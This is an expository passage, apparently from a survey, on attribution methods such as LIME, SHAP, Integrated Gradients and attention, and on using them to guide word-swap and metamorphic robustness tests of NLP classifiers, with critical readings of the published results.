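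Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts the type of answer a question calls for. The network had sensibly learned that "how many" calls for a number, but it also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, apparently because of questions such as "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" One robustness test would be to put a different name in the question and see whether the predicted type changes.

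| Explainer | What it needs from the model | Runs for a question of n words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output probability | n + 1 |
| LIME | Output probability | 5,000 by default |
| SHAP, exact | Output probability | 2ⁿ |
| Kernel SHAP | Output probability | Set by the tester |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients and word vectors | Usually 20 to 300 |
| Attention weights | Internal weights | 1 |

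In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) tried to avoid running a classifier repeatedly by training a small network to predict LIME's or SHAP's scores from the classifier's internal vectors. They report about 92% agreement with the original scores, using roughly 10,000 times less computation. Such a network will also reproduce any mistakes in the scores it learned from.

### A worked example with redundant words

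Suppose a film review consists of the words "superb", "brilliant" and "film". A classifier gives the review a 0.9 probability of being favourable if "superb" or "brilliant" is present, and 0.1 otherwise.

Occlusion gives every word a score of zero. Removing A leaves B in the review, so the output stays at 0.9. Removing B also has no effect, because A remains, and C doesn't affect the output.

SHAP averages each word's effect on the output over the six orders in which the three words can be added. Whichever of A and B is added first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. A comes before B in three of the six orders and after it in the other three, so each scores 0.8 × 3/6 = 0.4. C scores zero.

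LIME gives the same scores if it uses each of the eight possible versions once, with equal weight. The output is 0.9 in all four versions that contain A. Without A, it is 0.9 in two versions and 0.1 in the other two, an average of 0.5. Because the versions are balanced, the coefficient of A is the difference between these averages, 0.4. The average is 0.7 both with and without C, so C scores zero. With the default sampling and weights that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, LIME gives A and B about 0.33 each and C about 0.14, even though C has no effect on the output. A linear formula cannot express "A or B" exactly, and when the versions are not balanced, some of the resulting error ends up in the score for C.

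Integrated Gradients needs an output that changes smoothly, for example 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), where a and b rise from 0 to 1 as words A and B go from absent to present. The gradient with respect to a is 0.8(1 − b). When both words are present, b is 1, so this gradient is zero and A seems irrelevant. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient as a and b rise together from 0 to 1, which gives 0.4 for each word.

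Occlusion and SHAP disagree here because they measure different things. Occlusion correctly shows that deleting any single word leaves the answer unchanged, while SHAP correctly shows that the answer depends on "superb" and "brilliant" together. A tester who follows SHAP and replaces only "superb" will see no change and may conclude that the model is robust, when it is still using "brilliant". A tester who follows occlusion has no reason to choose either word over "film". To find out how the model handles these words, the tester has to change both at once.

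Li and colleagues found redundancy in real networks too. One of the 50 numbers in each GloVe vector dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant. Removing both and retraining did not reduce accuracy. For words, they proposed searching for the smallest set whose deletion changes the prediction, which in the example is A and B. Later explanation methods score pairs of words directly.

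### Why attention weights are a weaker guide

Attention weights, which many language models compute for every position in a text, are incomplete as importance scores because a word can affect the output in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, information also travels through the network's memory, and attention weights do not reflect this. The weights are still appealing because they require no computation beyond a single run of the model.

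Experiments also cast doubt on attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). The same paper describes a study by Serrano and Smith, who deleted words in order of importance to see how soon the prediction changed. Rankings that combined attention with gradients predicted the effect of these deletions better than attention alone. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace altered the weights as if they were independent of the rest of the network, although a trained network computes them with its own parameters. This is a fair objection to the claim that attention explains nothing, but a tester needs evidence that the answer depends on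 the word with the most attention.

Most of that debate concerned classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes. Newer results for text-generating models are mixed. *ICE* (2026) compared attention with gradients in several languages. Gradients scored higher for faithfulness with one model in French (73.4% to 59.6%), but attention scored slightly higher with another model in German (82.7% to 80.4%).

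Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, joined a story to a science passage that answered a question, then checked whether explainers scored the relevant words in the science passage higher than the words in the story. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers, ranked last of ten explainers on all four models. Only the ranking is informative, because their own explainer scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on a measure that, by their definition, cannot exceed 1 for that explainer.

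The keyword a tester identifies from attention may also depend on how the attention weights are combined. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that scores based on average and maximum attention correlated moderately with each other, but that rollout scores were almost uncorrelated with either.

### From word pieces to a ranking

Modern language models often split words into pieces called tokens, and explainers usually score each token separately. Since the test replaces whole words, the tester needs one score per word. With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the tester can add up the token scores, because they are shares of a total. With occlusion and LIME, it is better to delete all of a word's tokens together.

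Without this step, the ranking can favour words that remain whole. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, used prompts with labels such as "Passage" and "Question". The models split "Passage" in two, and its pieces received lower scores than the whole word "Question". In one model, the piece "age" scored below zero.

The tester then ranks the words from the highest score to the lowest. Ranking by absolute value would be a mistake for this test, since it could put a word with a large negative score first. Such a word makes the model's answer less likely, so replacing it will often make that answer more likely.

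### Explaining with fluent text

Deleting words produces text that no one would write. If half the words in the Warsaw question are missing, the model may respond oddly because it wasn't trained on such fragments, and the explainer will attribute the odd response to the missing words. Integrated Gradients has a related problem because its empty input and the points along its path don't correspond to real text.

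*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to replace words instead of deleting them. A program marks the words to replace, and the language model fills those gaps without changing any other word. It writes only one text for each set of marked words. These restrictions are meant to avoid a problem with free paraphrasing, which changes wording, grammar and tone together, making it hard to tell which change affected the classifier.

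The program uses the language model to create 20 rewrites of each input. Ten are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction and ten to reverse it, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great" rather than "poor". As in LIME, the program then runs the classifier on the rewrites and fits a weighted linear formula.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They took 50 correctly classified inputs from each of three datasets and compared the explainers' word rankings with the words people had marked as important. The table shows ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would give about 0.5. LLiMe is an earlier method that uses free paraphrases.

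| Explainer | Film reviews (SST-2) | Toxic posts (HateXplain) | Ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets, though its lead over Integrated Gradients on film reviews is tiny for a test on only 50 inputs. The result also depends on which language model does the rewriting. The table gives LIME-LLM's scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.578 on film reviews and 0.550 on toxic posts, below Integrated Gradients on both.

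LIME's results on the last two datasets are suspiciously bad. An explainer with no signal would score about 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on the ungrammatical sentences, which means that it tended to rank the marked words last. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken sentences provide no signal when the task is to judge grammar, but that would not explain a score so far below 0.5. The sign may have been reversed, which would happen if the program explained the class "acceptable" when the prediction was "unacceptable". The same error would roughly cancel out on the film reviews, half of which were positive, and LIME did score close to 0.5 there. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, LIME's true score on the ungrammatical sentences would be about 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM's.

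A more basic problem for robustness testing is that the evaluation rewards agreement with people. A tester wants to find the word the model relied on, which may be one that no person would mark, like "Posting" in the messages about atheism. An explainer that correctly identified such a word would lose points. LIME-LLM may also have an advantage on this measure, because it targets words that seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and its developers adjusted the prompts using examples with important words already marked. The fluent rewrites are a sensible way to avoid broken text, but the experiment does not show that they reveal more about what BERT used.

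### Models that generate text or sit behind an API

A text-generating model produces its answer one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Each token has its own probability, which depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so the tester has to decide how much of the answer to explain. Pramanik and colleagues explain the probability of one chosen token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes an explainer that scores the prompt separately for each generated token and then combines the scores.

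Shilpika and colleagues explain the whole response. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token at position μ is

A_μ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token μ unknown) ]

They obtain P(r | p) by forcing the model to produce the original response and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For the denominator, they put every token in the model's vocabulary at position μ in turn and average the results, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. This avoids deletions but takes a lot of computation. They tested the method on seven prompts and eight models, none with more than about 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

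For the swap test, explaining the whole answer seems the better choice when it is short, because the first token may be a word like "The" that is unrelated to the content. Long answers are harder to explain because, if a model writes out its reasoning first, a word in the question may affect the final answer only through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these steps. It tests the scores by removing sentences from the prompt in order of importance and measuring how quickly the original output becomes less likely. Combining this tracing with each of five explainers improved on the explainer alone in all 40 comparisons.

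Many models are available only through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns a response, so testers can't use Integrated Gradients or attention on them. Shilpika and colleagues note that token probabilities are easy to get from a model on one's own computer, but not through a vendor's API. Without these probabilities, a tester can ask the same question several times and use the share of responses that give the original answer, or record 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for such yes-or-no outputs in LIME.

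A word that matters to an open model may matter little to a closed one, so keywords found with the open model may not be suitable for testing the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that attention patterns were similar across models, but scores based on removing parts of the input and measuring the effect agreed much less.

The other difficulty is the number of model calls. At its default setting, LIME takes 2.5 million calls to find the keywords for 500 questions. LIME-LLM would need 10,000, plus 500 calls to the model that writes the alternatives. Occlusion needs 11 calls for a ten-word question, but a tester could use the same number to replace each word with a synonym in turn and see directly which replacements change the answer. An explainer based on deletions therefore saves few or no API calls. It can still save work if people have to check every edited question, because they would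 check one replacement for a ten-word question instead of ten.

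## Changing the words and checking that the right answer stayed the same

Once an explainer has identified the keyword, the tester edits the text and decides what the right answer should now be. A mistake here makes the result misleading. For example, if a supposed synonym means something else, a model that changes its answer may be behaving correctly, but the tester will count the change as a failure.

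### Kinds of edit

The table lists six common kinds of edit, with an example of how each can go wrong. The examples appear in work by Morris and colleagues, in *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) and in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026).

| Edit | What it tests | Right answer should | Edit that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary synonym | Whether the model recognises the same meaning in another word | Stay the same | "worthy of our respect" → "costly of our respect" |
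| Substitute that fits the context | The same, using words that are likely in that sentence | Stay the same | "after 100% charged" → "after 100% indicted" |
| Embedding neighbour | Whether the model follows a word's meaning or its vector | Depend on the neighbour | "riveting" → "baffling" |
| Deletion | Whether the answer depends on that word | Depend on the word | "I do not like the movie" → "I do like the movie" |
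| Inserted distractor | Whether the model ignores irrelevant text | Stay the same | "a fresh perspective" → "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" |
| Rewriting by a language model | Whether the answer survives new wording | Stay or change, as the tester requested | "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" → "The acting was good, but the plot was weak" |

Dictionaries and similar databases list related words, but these may not match the original word's meaning in the sentence. To find substitutes that fit the context, a program hides the original word and uses a model such as BERT to fill the gap. This usually gives a grammatical sentence, but "good" and "bad" fit equally well into most gaps in a film review. The program that produced "indicted" worked this way. "Indicted" is a synonym of "charged" in a sentence about a court case, but not in one about an iPhone.

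Chen and Besenk present the last two examples as ordinary illustrations, but "terrible" adds a criticism that the original review didn't contain. Replacing "superb" with "good" is less serious, though in a review that also calls the plot weak, it could change the overall verdict from positive to negative.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester who edits thousands of texts can't ask people for the right answer to each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is anything that can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids the problem by checking a relation between two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as

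Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Let x₁ be the original text, x₂ the edited text and f the model. If x₁ and x₂ stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must stand in the relation Rₒ. In a synonym test, Rᵢ is "x₂ is x₁ with one word replaced by a synonym" and Rₒ is "the two outputs are the same". The 2018 swap test has this form, although it also used known answers to select its questions.

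Cho and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. After a paraphrase it answered "entailment", meaning that the second sentence did follow. Since a paraphrase shouldn't affect the answer, at least one of the two must be wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing which. (In this case "neutral" was right.)

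Metamorphic testing can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer to both the original and the edited text. When Cho and colleagues compared it with ordinary testing on labelled data, ordinary testing found more faults, but metamorphic testing also found some that ordinary testing had missed. This can happen when a model answers the original text correctly and the edited text wrongly.

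They collected 191 relations from 44 papers. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent, and the next largest group requires them to differ. Others specify the direction of the change. For instance, adding "very" to a favourable review should make the predicted sentiment stronger. They then tried 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

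| Edit | Required outputs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonym | Same | 19% |
| Antonym | Different | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
| Removed keywords | Different | 39% |

These models, from 2023 and 2024, seem to have been worse at changing their answers than at keeping them. However, some of the violations in the lower rows may be correct behaviour, because replacing a word in a long passage with its antonym needn't change the answer to a question about another part. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found many false positives, mostly because of limitations of the method, so the table is weak evidence of overstability.

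### Including edits that should change the answer

A model can pass the 2018 synonym test by ignoring the keyword. Adding edits that should change the answer removes this advantage. Suppose a tester edits 100 film reviews twice, once with a synonym and once with an antonym that reverses the verdict. Model A always repeats its original answer, which was correct, so it gets all 100 synonym edits right but none of the antonym edits. Model B gets 80 of each right, for a total of 160.

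| Model | Correct on synonym edits | Correct on antonym edits | Correct on both edits of the same review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 60 to 80 |

On synonyms alone, the overstable model A scores 100% and model B scores 80%. Averaged over all 200 edits, model B leads 80% to 50%. The gap widens when we count only the reviews on which a model gets both edits right, because model A then gets no credit for giving the same answer to both.

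In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested models with contrast sets, groups of texts that differ only slightly from an ordinary test example but usually have a different right answer. In a task about the order of events, for example, they changed "once she was picked" to "before she was picked", so that the other event came first. They measured contrast consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model answers the original and every edited version correctly.

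NLP researchers, usually the people who had created the original dataset, wrote the edits for ten datasets. Gardner and colleagues preferred experts to programs because a program that reliably changes the right answer usually has to be able to do the task already. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. The table shows the four datasets on which they also tested people.

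| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (questions about who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

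The models, which were among the best of 2020, did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets. The score fell most on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic, from 79.9 to 54.2. People's scores hardly changed on IMDb, so the model's loss there was probably not due to unclear or harder texts. On Quoref, people's scores fell by almost seven points, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's fifteen-point loss.

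Gardner and colleagues wrote the edits without looking at any model's responses, so that the test wouldn't be tailored to one model's weaknesses. An explainer, by contrast, selects words according to how one particular model uses them. The same contrast sets can therefore be used to compare several models fairly, while a test guided by an explainer is better suited to finding one model's weak points. Gardner and colleagues also stress that such tests can show that a model fails but not that it is reliable, because no one can write every possible edit.

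### Automatic validity filters

Chen and Besenk check machine-made edits with two scores, one for meaning and one for fluency. To check the meaning, they use a model trained to recognise entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their score is the smaller of two probabilities:

M(x, x′) = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) )

The original and edited sentences must entail each other, because an edit can lose information without contradicting the original. "The acting and the plot were superb" entails "The acting was superb", but not the other way round.

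To check fluency, they use GPT-2, an early text-generating model from 2019. Its loss L on a text is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens, where each probability depends on the tokens before it. Perplexity, or PPL, is e to the power L and is high when the text surprises the model. The fluency score is the rise in log-perplexity caused by the edit:

log( PPL(x′) / PPL(x) ) = L(x′) − L(x)

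Chen and Besenk keep an edit if its entailment score is above 0.08 and its log-perplexity rises by no more than 0.3, or a 35% increase in perplexity. Measuring the rise rather than the final value avoids penalising edits to text that was already unusual.

The next table applies these rules to the sentence "The acting was superb", with an assumed loss of 3.0. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

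| Edited sentence | P(original entails edit) | P(edit entails original) | Smaller of the two | Loss | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was excellent | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.9 | −0.1 | Keep |
| The acting was awful | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.1 | Reject |

The antonym "awful" passes the fluency check because it sounds natural here, so only the entailment check rejects it. An ungrammatical edit can fail the fluency check but pass the entailment check, because bad grammar often has little effect on entailment models.

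An entailment threshold of 0.08 is very lenient. Chen and Besenk chose both thresholds by looking at how many failures remained at different settings, not by asking people which edits were acceptable, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. Their own example, "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", shows the risk because it passes both checks, with an entailment score of 0.65 and a log-perplexity rise of 0.25.

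The filter also depends on a language model, which can make mistakes. In the example from Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers when judging entailment, the same task the filter requires. Entailment holds between statements, so a tester who edits questions would also first have to turn them into statements, such as "A certain number of people lived in Warsaw in 1939."

Huang and colleagues compare embeddings instead. If a long sentence changes by only one word, its embedding may hardly move, even if the new word reverses the meaning. Their program, AEON, therefore also compares windows of about five tokens around each change:

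similarity = 0.1 × lowest window similarity + 0.2 × average window similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity

AEON scores fluency by hiding each token in turn and using BERT to estimate the probability of the actual token. It then combines the lowest probability with the average. In one example, an edit changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a film review. The edited sentence narrowly passed the fluency check, but AEON scored its similarity to the original at 0.58, below the 0.87 required for film reviews.

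The same edit can change the right answer in one task but not in another, so Huang and colleagues set a separate similarity threshold for each task, such as 0.90 for judging entailment. For edits that should change the meaning, they suggest reversing the filter to discard those with high similarity. That would remove antonym swaps that changed the meaning too little, but it would also let through edits that turn the text into nonsense, so the fluency check would still be needed.

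### How invalid edits exaggerate fragility

Morris and colleagues showed in 2020 how much a published failure rate can depend on the validity filter. They asked people to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether edits by two attacks preserved the original meaning. They proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

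They then made TextFooler stricter. They used human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new text, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success, original attack | Success, stricter attack |
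|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate also fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8% on two entailment datasets. Most of the decline came from the rule about word similarity. Without that rule, the success rate on the five datasets rose to between 53% and 87%.

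Some of the lost successes may have been valid edits, because a strict similarity rule also excludes reasonable synonyms. The original attack fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems fairly harmless, but the stricter attack found no successful edit for that review. The stricter attack's success rates are therefore closer to a lower limit on how often valid synonyms could fool BERT. BERT still made some clear errors under the stricter attack. Its prediction changed from negative to positive when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "Skip the films".

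Huang and colleagues estimated the size of the problem more directly, by asking people to judge edits that had seemed to make a model fail. They produced 8,000 edited texts with four methods, and BERT-based classifiers seemed to fail on 3,262 of them, or 41%. Three people judged each of 500 such failures, and in 44% of them the edit had changed the right answer. If that share applies to all the failures, about 1,830 were real, and the failure rate falls from 41% to 23%. The paper instead gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, but that is 44% of 3,262, so it appears to be the number of false alarms.

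People judged that 71% of the 500 edits had changed the meaning. Far fewer had changed the right answer, because many changes of meaning don't matter for a given task. People also found 57% of the edits unnatural, and only 15% both preserved the meaning and read well. Filtering with AEON reduced the share of reported failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26%, and a person still has to discard those that remain.

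### Whether word swaps are too narrow a test

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that NLP researchers borrowed too narrow a notion of robustness from image research, one that requires a model to keep its answer for every input within a small distance of the original. For text, researchers measure that distance between word vectors, so the permitted range can include antonyms. Almost no points in that range correspond to real words, so a guarantee may fail because of an input that no one could write. Their broader objection is that single-word swaps, even when they preserve the right answer, leave most rewordings untested. A model that handles every synonym swap in "the movie was good" may still misjudge "an enjoyable thriller".

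They propose testing linguistic rules instead. A rule produces new texts that contain some feature of language, such as negation, and whose right answers the tester knows. Those answers may differ from the original one. A model is "semantically robust" to the rule if

average p′ ≥ p − τ

where p is the model's ordinary performance, p′ is its performance on the new texts and τ is the loss the tester will tolerate. Both measures run from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. The definition lets a poor model pass easily, since its own low p sets the standard, so a tester has to report p as well.

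La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested film-review classifiers with templates such as "It is false that this [category] movie is [very] [good]", which is negative whatever words fill the gaps. Small networks that scored about 90% on ordinary reviews scored only 40% to 48% on negated ones, no better than chance. BERT was about as accurate on ordinary reviews but did much better on the templates, scoring 79% on negation, 70% on reviews that mixed praise and criticism, and 85% on sarcasm.

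They also trained some of the small networks to be robust in the older sense, so that slight shifts in word vectors wouldn't change the answer. This didn't consistently help on the templates. One type of network fell from 47% to 29% on mixed reviews, while another rose from 38% to 50% on negation, which is only chance level. Adding examples of negation to the training data helped some networks more, raising one type from 48% to 64%.

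The experiments support the claim that tolerance of small word changes doesn't guarantee an understanding of negation, but they may have measured accuracy on harder sentences rather than robustness. A template may have little in common with any review the model has already classified, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which word caused it. A swap test changes one word and compares two answers, which makes the cause easier to find but covers much less of the language. A tester can get some of the advantages of both by negating a sentence that contains the keyword and checking the model's new answer against the new right answer.

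## Whether the explainer finds more failures than chance

The 2018 swap test couldn't show whether LIME's choice of word mattered, because Rychalska and colleagues did not make the same edits to other words. Other researchers have compared an explainer's choices with random or low-scoring words. The explainer usually found more failures, but its lead over random choice ranged from large to none, depending on the model and the edit.

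### How to design a control

The most direct control is to make the same kind of edit to a randomly chosen word in the same text. The random word and the explainer's keyword should come from the same pool, so if the tester excludes words like "the" when looking for the keyword, the random choice should exclude them too. Both edits must also pass the same validity filter. Repeating the random choice a few times and averaging the results helps, since a single draw from a short question will often pick the keyword by chance.

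Editing the lowest-scored word tests whether the scores reflect something about the model, not whether the explainer finds more failures than chance. Suppose a model fails on 30% of texts after keyword edits, 28% after random edits and 5% after edits to the lowest-scored word. The explainer has identified words that hardly matter, so its scores clearly reflect something about the model. But a tester who uses it gains only two percentage points over chance.

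If the edit inserts text instead of replacing a word, the tester can build one phrase from words that tend to score high and another from words that tend to score low. The phrases should be about equally long and natural, because a long or clumsy addition may cause errors whatever words it contains.

When both edits start from the same texts, the tester should compare them text by text. Here is an invented result for 200 questions:

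| | Random-word edit changes the answer | Random-word edit does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword edit changes the answer | 30 | 30 |
| Keyword edit does not | 10 | 130 |

The failure rate is 30% for keywords and 20% for random words. The 160 questions on which both edits had the same effect tell us nothing about which is more damaging. On the other 40, the keyword edit alone caused a failure 30 times and the random edit alone 10 times. If the choice of word made no difference, we would expect about 20 of each, and the gap in standard errors is

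(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

This is McNemar's test. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated, as in the rough calculation for the 2018 results, would give a difference of only 2.3 standard errors. Some questions are fragile whichever word the tester changes, and the paired comparison is more sensitive here because it removes that source of variation.

### Phrases built from high-scoring words

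Mudrakarta and colleagues used low-scoring words as a control in 2018. They applied Integrated Gradients to a network that answered questions about images with 61.1% accuracy, and noted which question words most often had the highest score. Many were generic, such as "what", "many" and "how". They then used such words to write phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning, and put these phrases in front of every question. For comparison, they tried similar phrases made of words that seemed unimportant to the network's answers.

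| Phrase before the question | Number of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 4 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 5 | 31.7% |
| Correct with all three phrases above | | 19.0% |
| "tell me" (control) | 2 | 51.3% |
| "answer this" (control) | 2 | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 4 | 49.8% |
| Correct with all three controls | | 46.9% |

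The phrases with high-scoring words did far more damage, though they were also longer on average. Length cannot explain the whole difference, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and their results are 17 points apart. But the sample is small, with only three handwritten phrases on each side, and the controls use low-scoring words rather than random ones. The experiment is good evidence that the scores reflected what the network used, but it doesn't measure how well someone would do by writing harmless phrases without an explainer.

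They repeated the test on Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of four operations, such as "pick the first row" or "take the maximum". Integrated Gradients showed that irrelevant words triggered some of these operations. For example, "not" could trigger a move to the next row. Four phrases containing such triggers, each tried before and after the question, together reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. The controls "please answer" and "do you know" together reduced it only to 27.1%.

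That comparison favours the explainer, since four phrases have more chances to cause an error than two. But Mudrakarta and colleagues also report that two of their phrases, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", alone reduced accuracy to 5.6%, compared with 27.1% for the two comparison phrases.

The explanations for this model also suggested a test that rearranges the table's rows instead of swapping words. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the model selected the operation "first", which gives the right answer only if the table lists the winner at the top. Its accuracy on tables with rearranged rows was 23%. Choosing question words at random would not have led a tester to this weakness.

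### Keeping only the high-scoring words

In another test, Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every question word except those that most often had the top score, then measured how much accuracy remained. The image model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy even when every question was empty, because it could often predict the answer from the image. When the only word left in any question was "color", it kept a little over 50%, so that word added only a small amount.

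The table model reached half of its accuracy with five items: the words "many", "number", "after" and "total", and a marker for question words that match the table. It still had separate information about which columns matched the question. About 37% of the operations it chose were the same as for an empty question, so part of its behaviour didn't depend on the question.

Both results show that the models ignored much of what they were asked. To show that the explainer had found the right words, one would also need to keep an equally large set chosen another way, such as the most common words in the dataset, which would also include words like "what" and "is".

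In a related experiment, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had a low score, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The image model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This is a sign of overstability, because few questions about a car have the same answer when they are about childhood. But it doesn't test the explainer, because they did not try nouns with high scores for comparison.

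### Distractor sentences that contain the keyword

Mudrakarta and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to study Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. They took 1,000 questions that QANet answered correctly and added a distractor to each passage, which changed the answer in 508 cases. The attack succeeded 37% of the time when the distractor lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution score, and 60% of the time otherwise.

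These percentages and the overall success rate imply that the groups contained about 400 and 600 questions, so the gap is much too large to be chance. The explanation is less certain, because a distractor that lacks an important noun probably also shares fewer words with the question, and the model may have responded to that overlap instead. A better control would compare distractors that omit one high-scoring noun with distractors that omit one low-scoring noun.

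They also show five distractors that failed at first but misled the model after they put the high-scoring words back. When the question asked who was Count of Melfi, "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not mislead the model, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. In three of the five, however, they also moved the sentence to the beginning of the passage, so the restored word may not be the only reason the distractor worked.

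### Random words and LIME's words on four datasets

*Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) was the first of these studies to use random words as a control on a large scale. It tested two text classifiers, FastText (a small, fast model that relies mainly on which words and word pairs occur in a text) and a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions). The datasets were short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and encyclopedia descriptions sorted by category (DBpedia).

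The researchers deleted one, three, five or eight words from each text, either the words LIME scored highest or random ones. They excluded very common words such as "the" from both selections and averaged the random results over three runs. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Original | One random word deleted | LIME's top word deleted | Eight random words deleted | LIME's top eight deleted |
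|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 18 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| IMDB | 233 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Yelp | 139 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| DBpedia | 51 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Deleting the word LIME ranked highest lowered the LSTM's accuracy 2.6 times as much as deleting a random word on SST2, and about five times as much on the other datasets. Desai and colleagues describe the difference as minor except on SST2, where they put it at up to 6.2 points, but their figures for the LSTM show a gap of up to 8.5 points on DBpedia, and of 11.8 points on SST2 when they deleted three words.

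For FastText, LIME was barely better than chance in most tests. Deleting LIME's top word reduced accuracy by at most half a point more than deleting a random word, and on IMDB the two results were identical. With eight deletions, LIME's choices reduced accuracy by five points more than random ones on SST2 but by less than one point more on IMDB and Yelp, and on DBpedia the random deletions reduced it slightly more. This is surprising, since FastText's simple way of combining words should suit LIME's linear formula. The researchers had even used FastText to choose how many altered texts LIME should generate, settling on 750 because accuracy after deleting the top word hardly depended on the number. The number may have mattered little because LIME's scores for FastText were poor at every setting, but the study did not check this.

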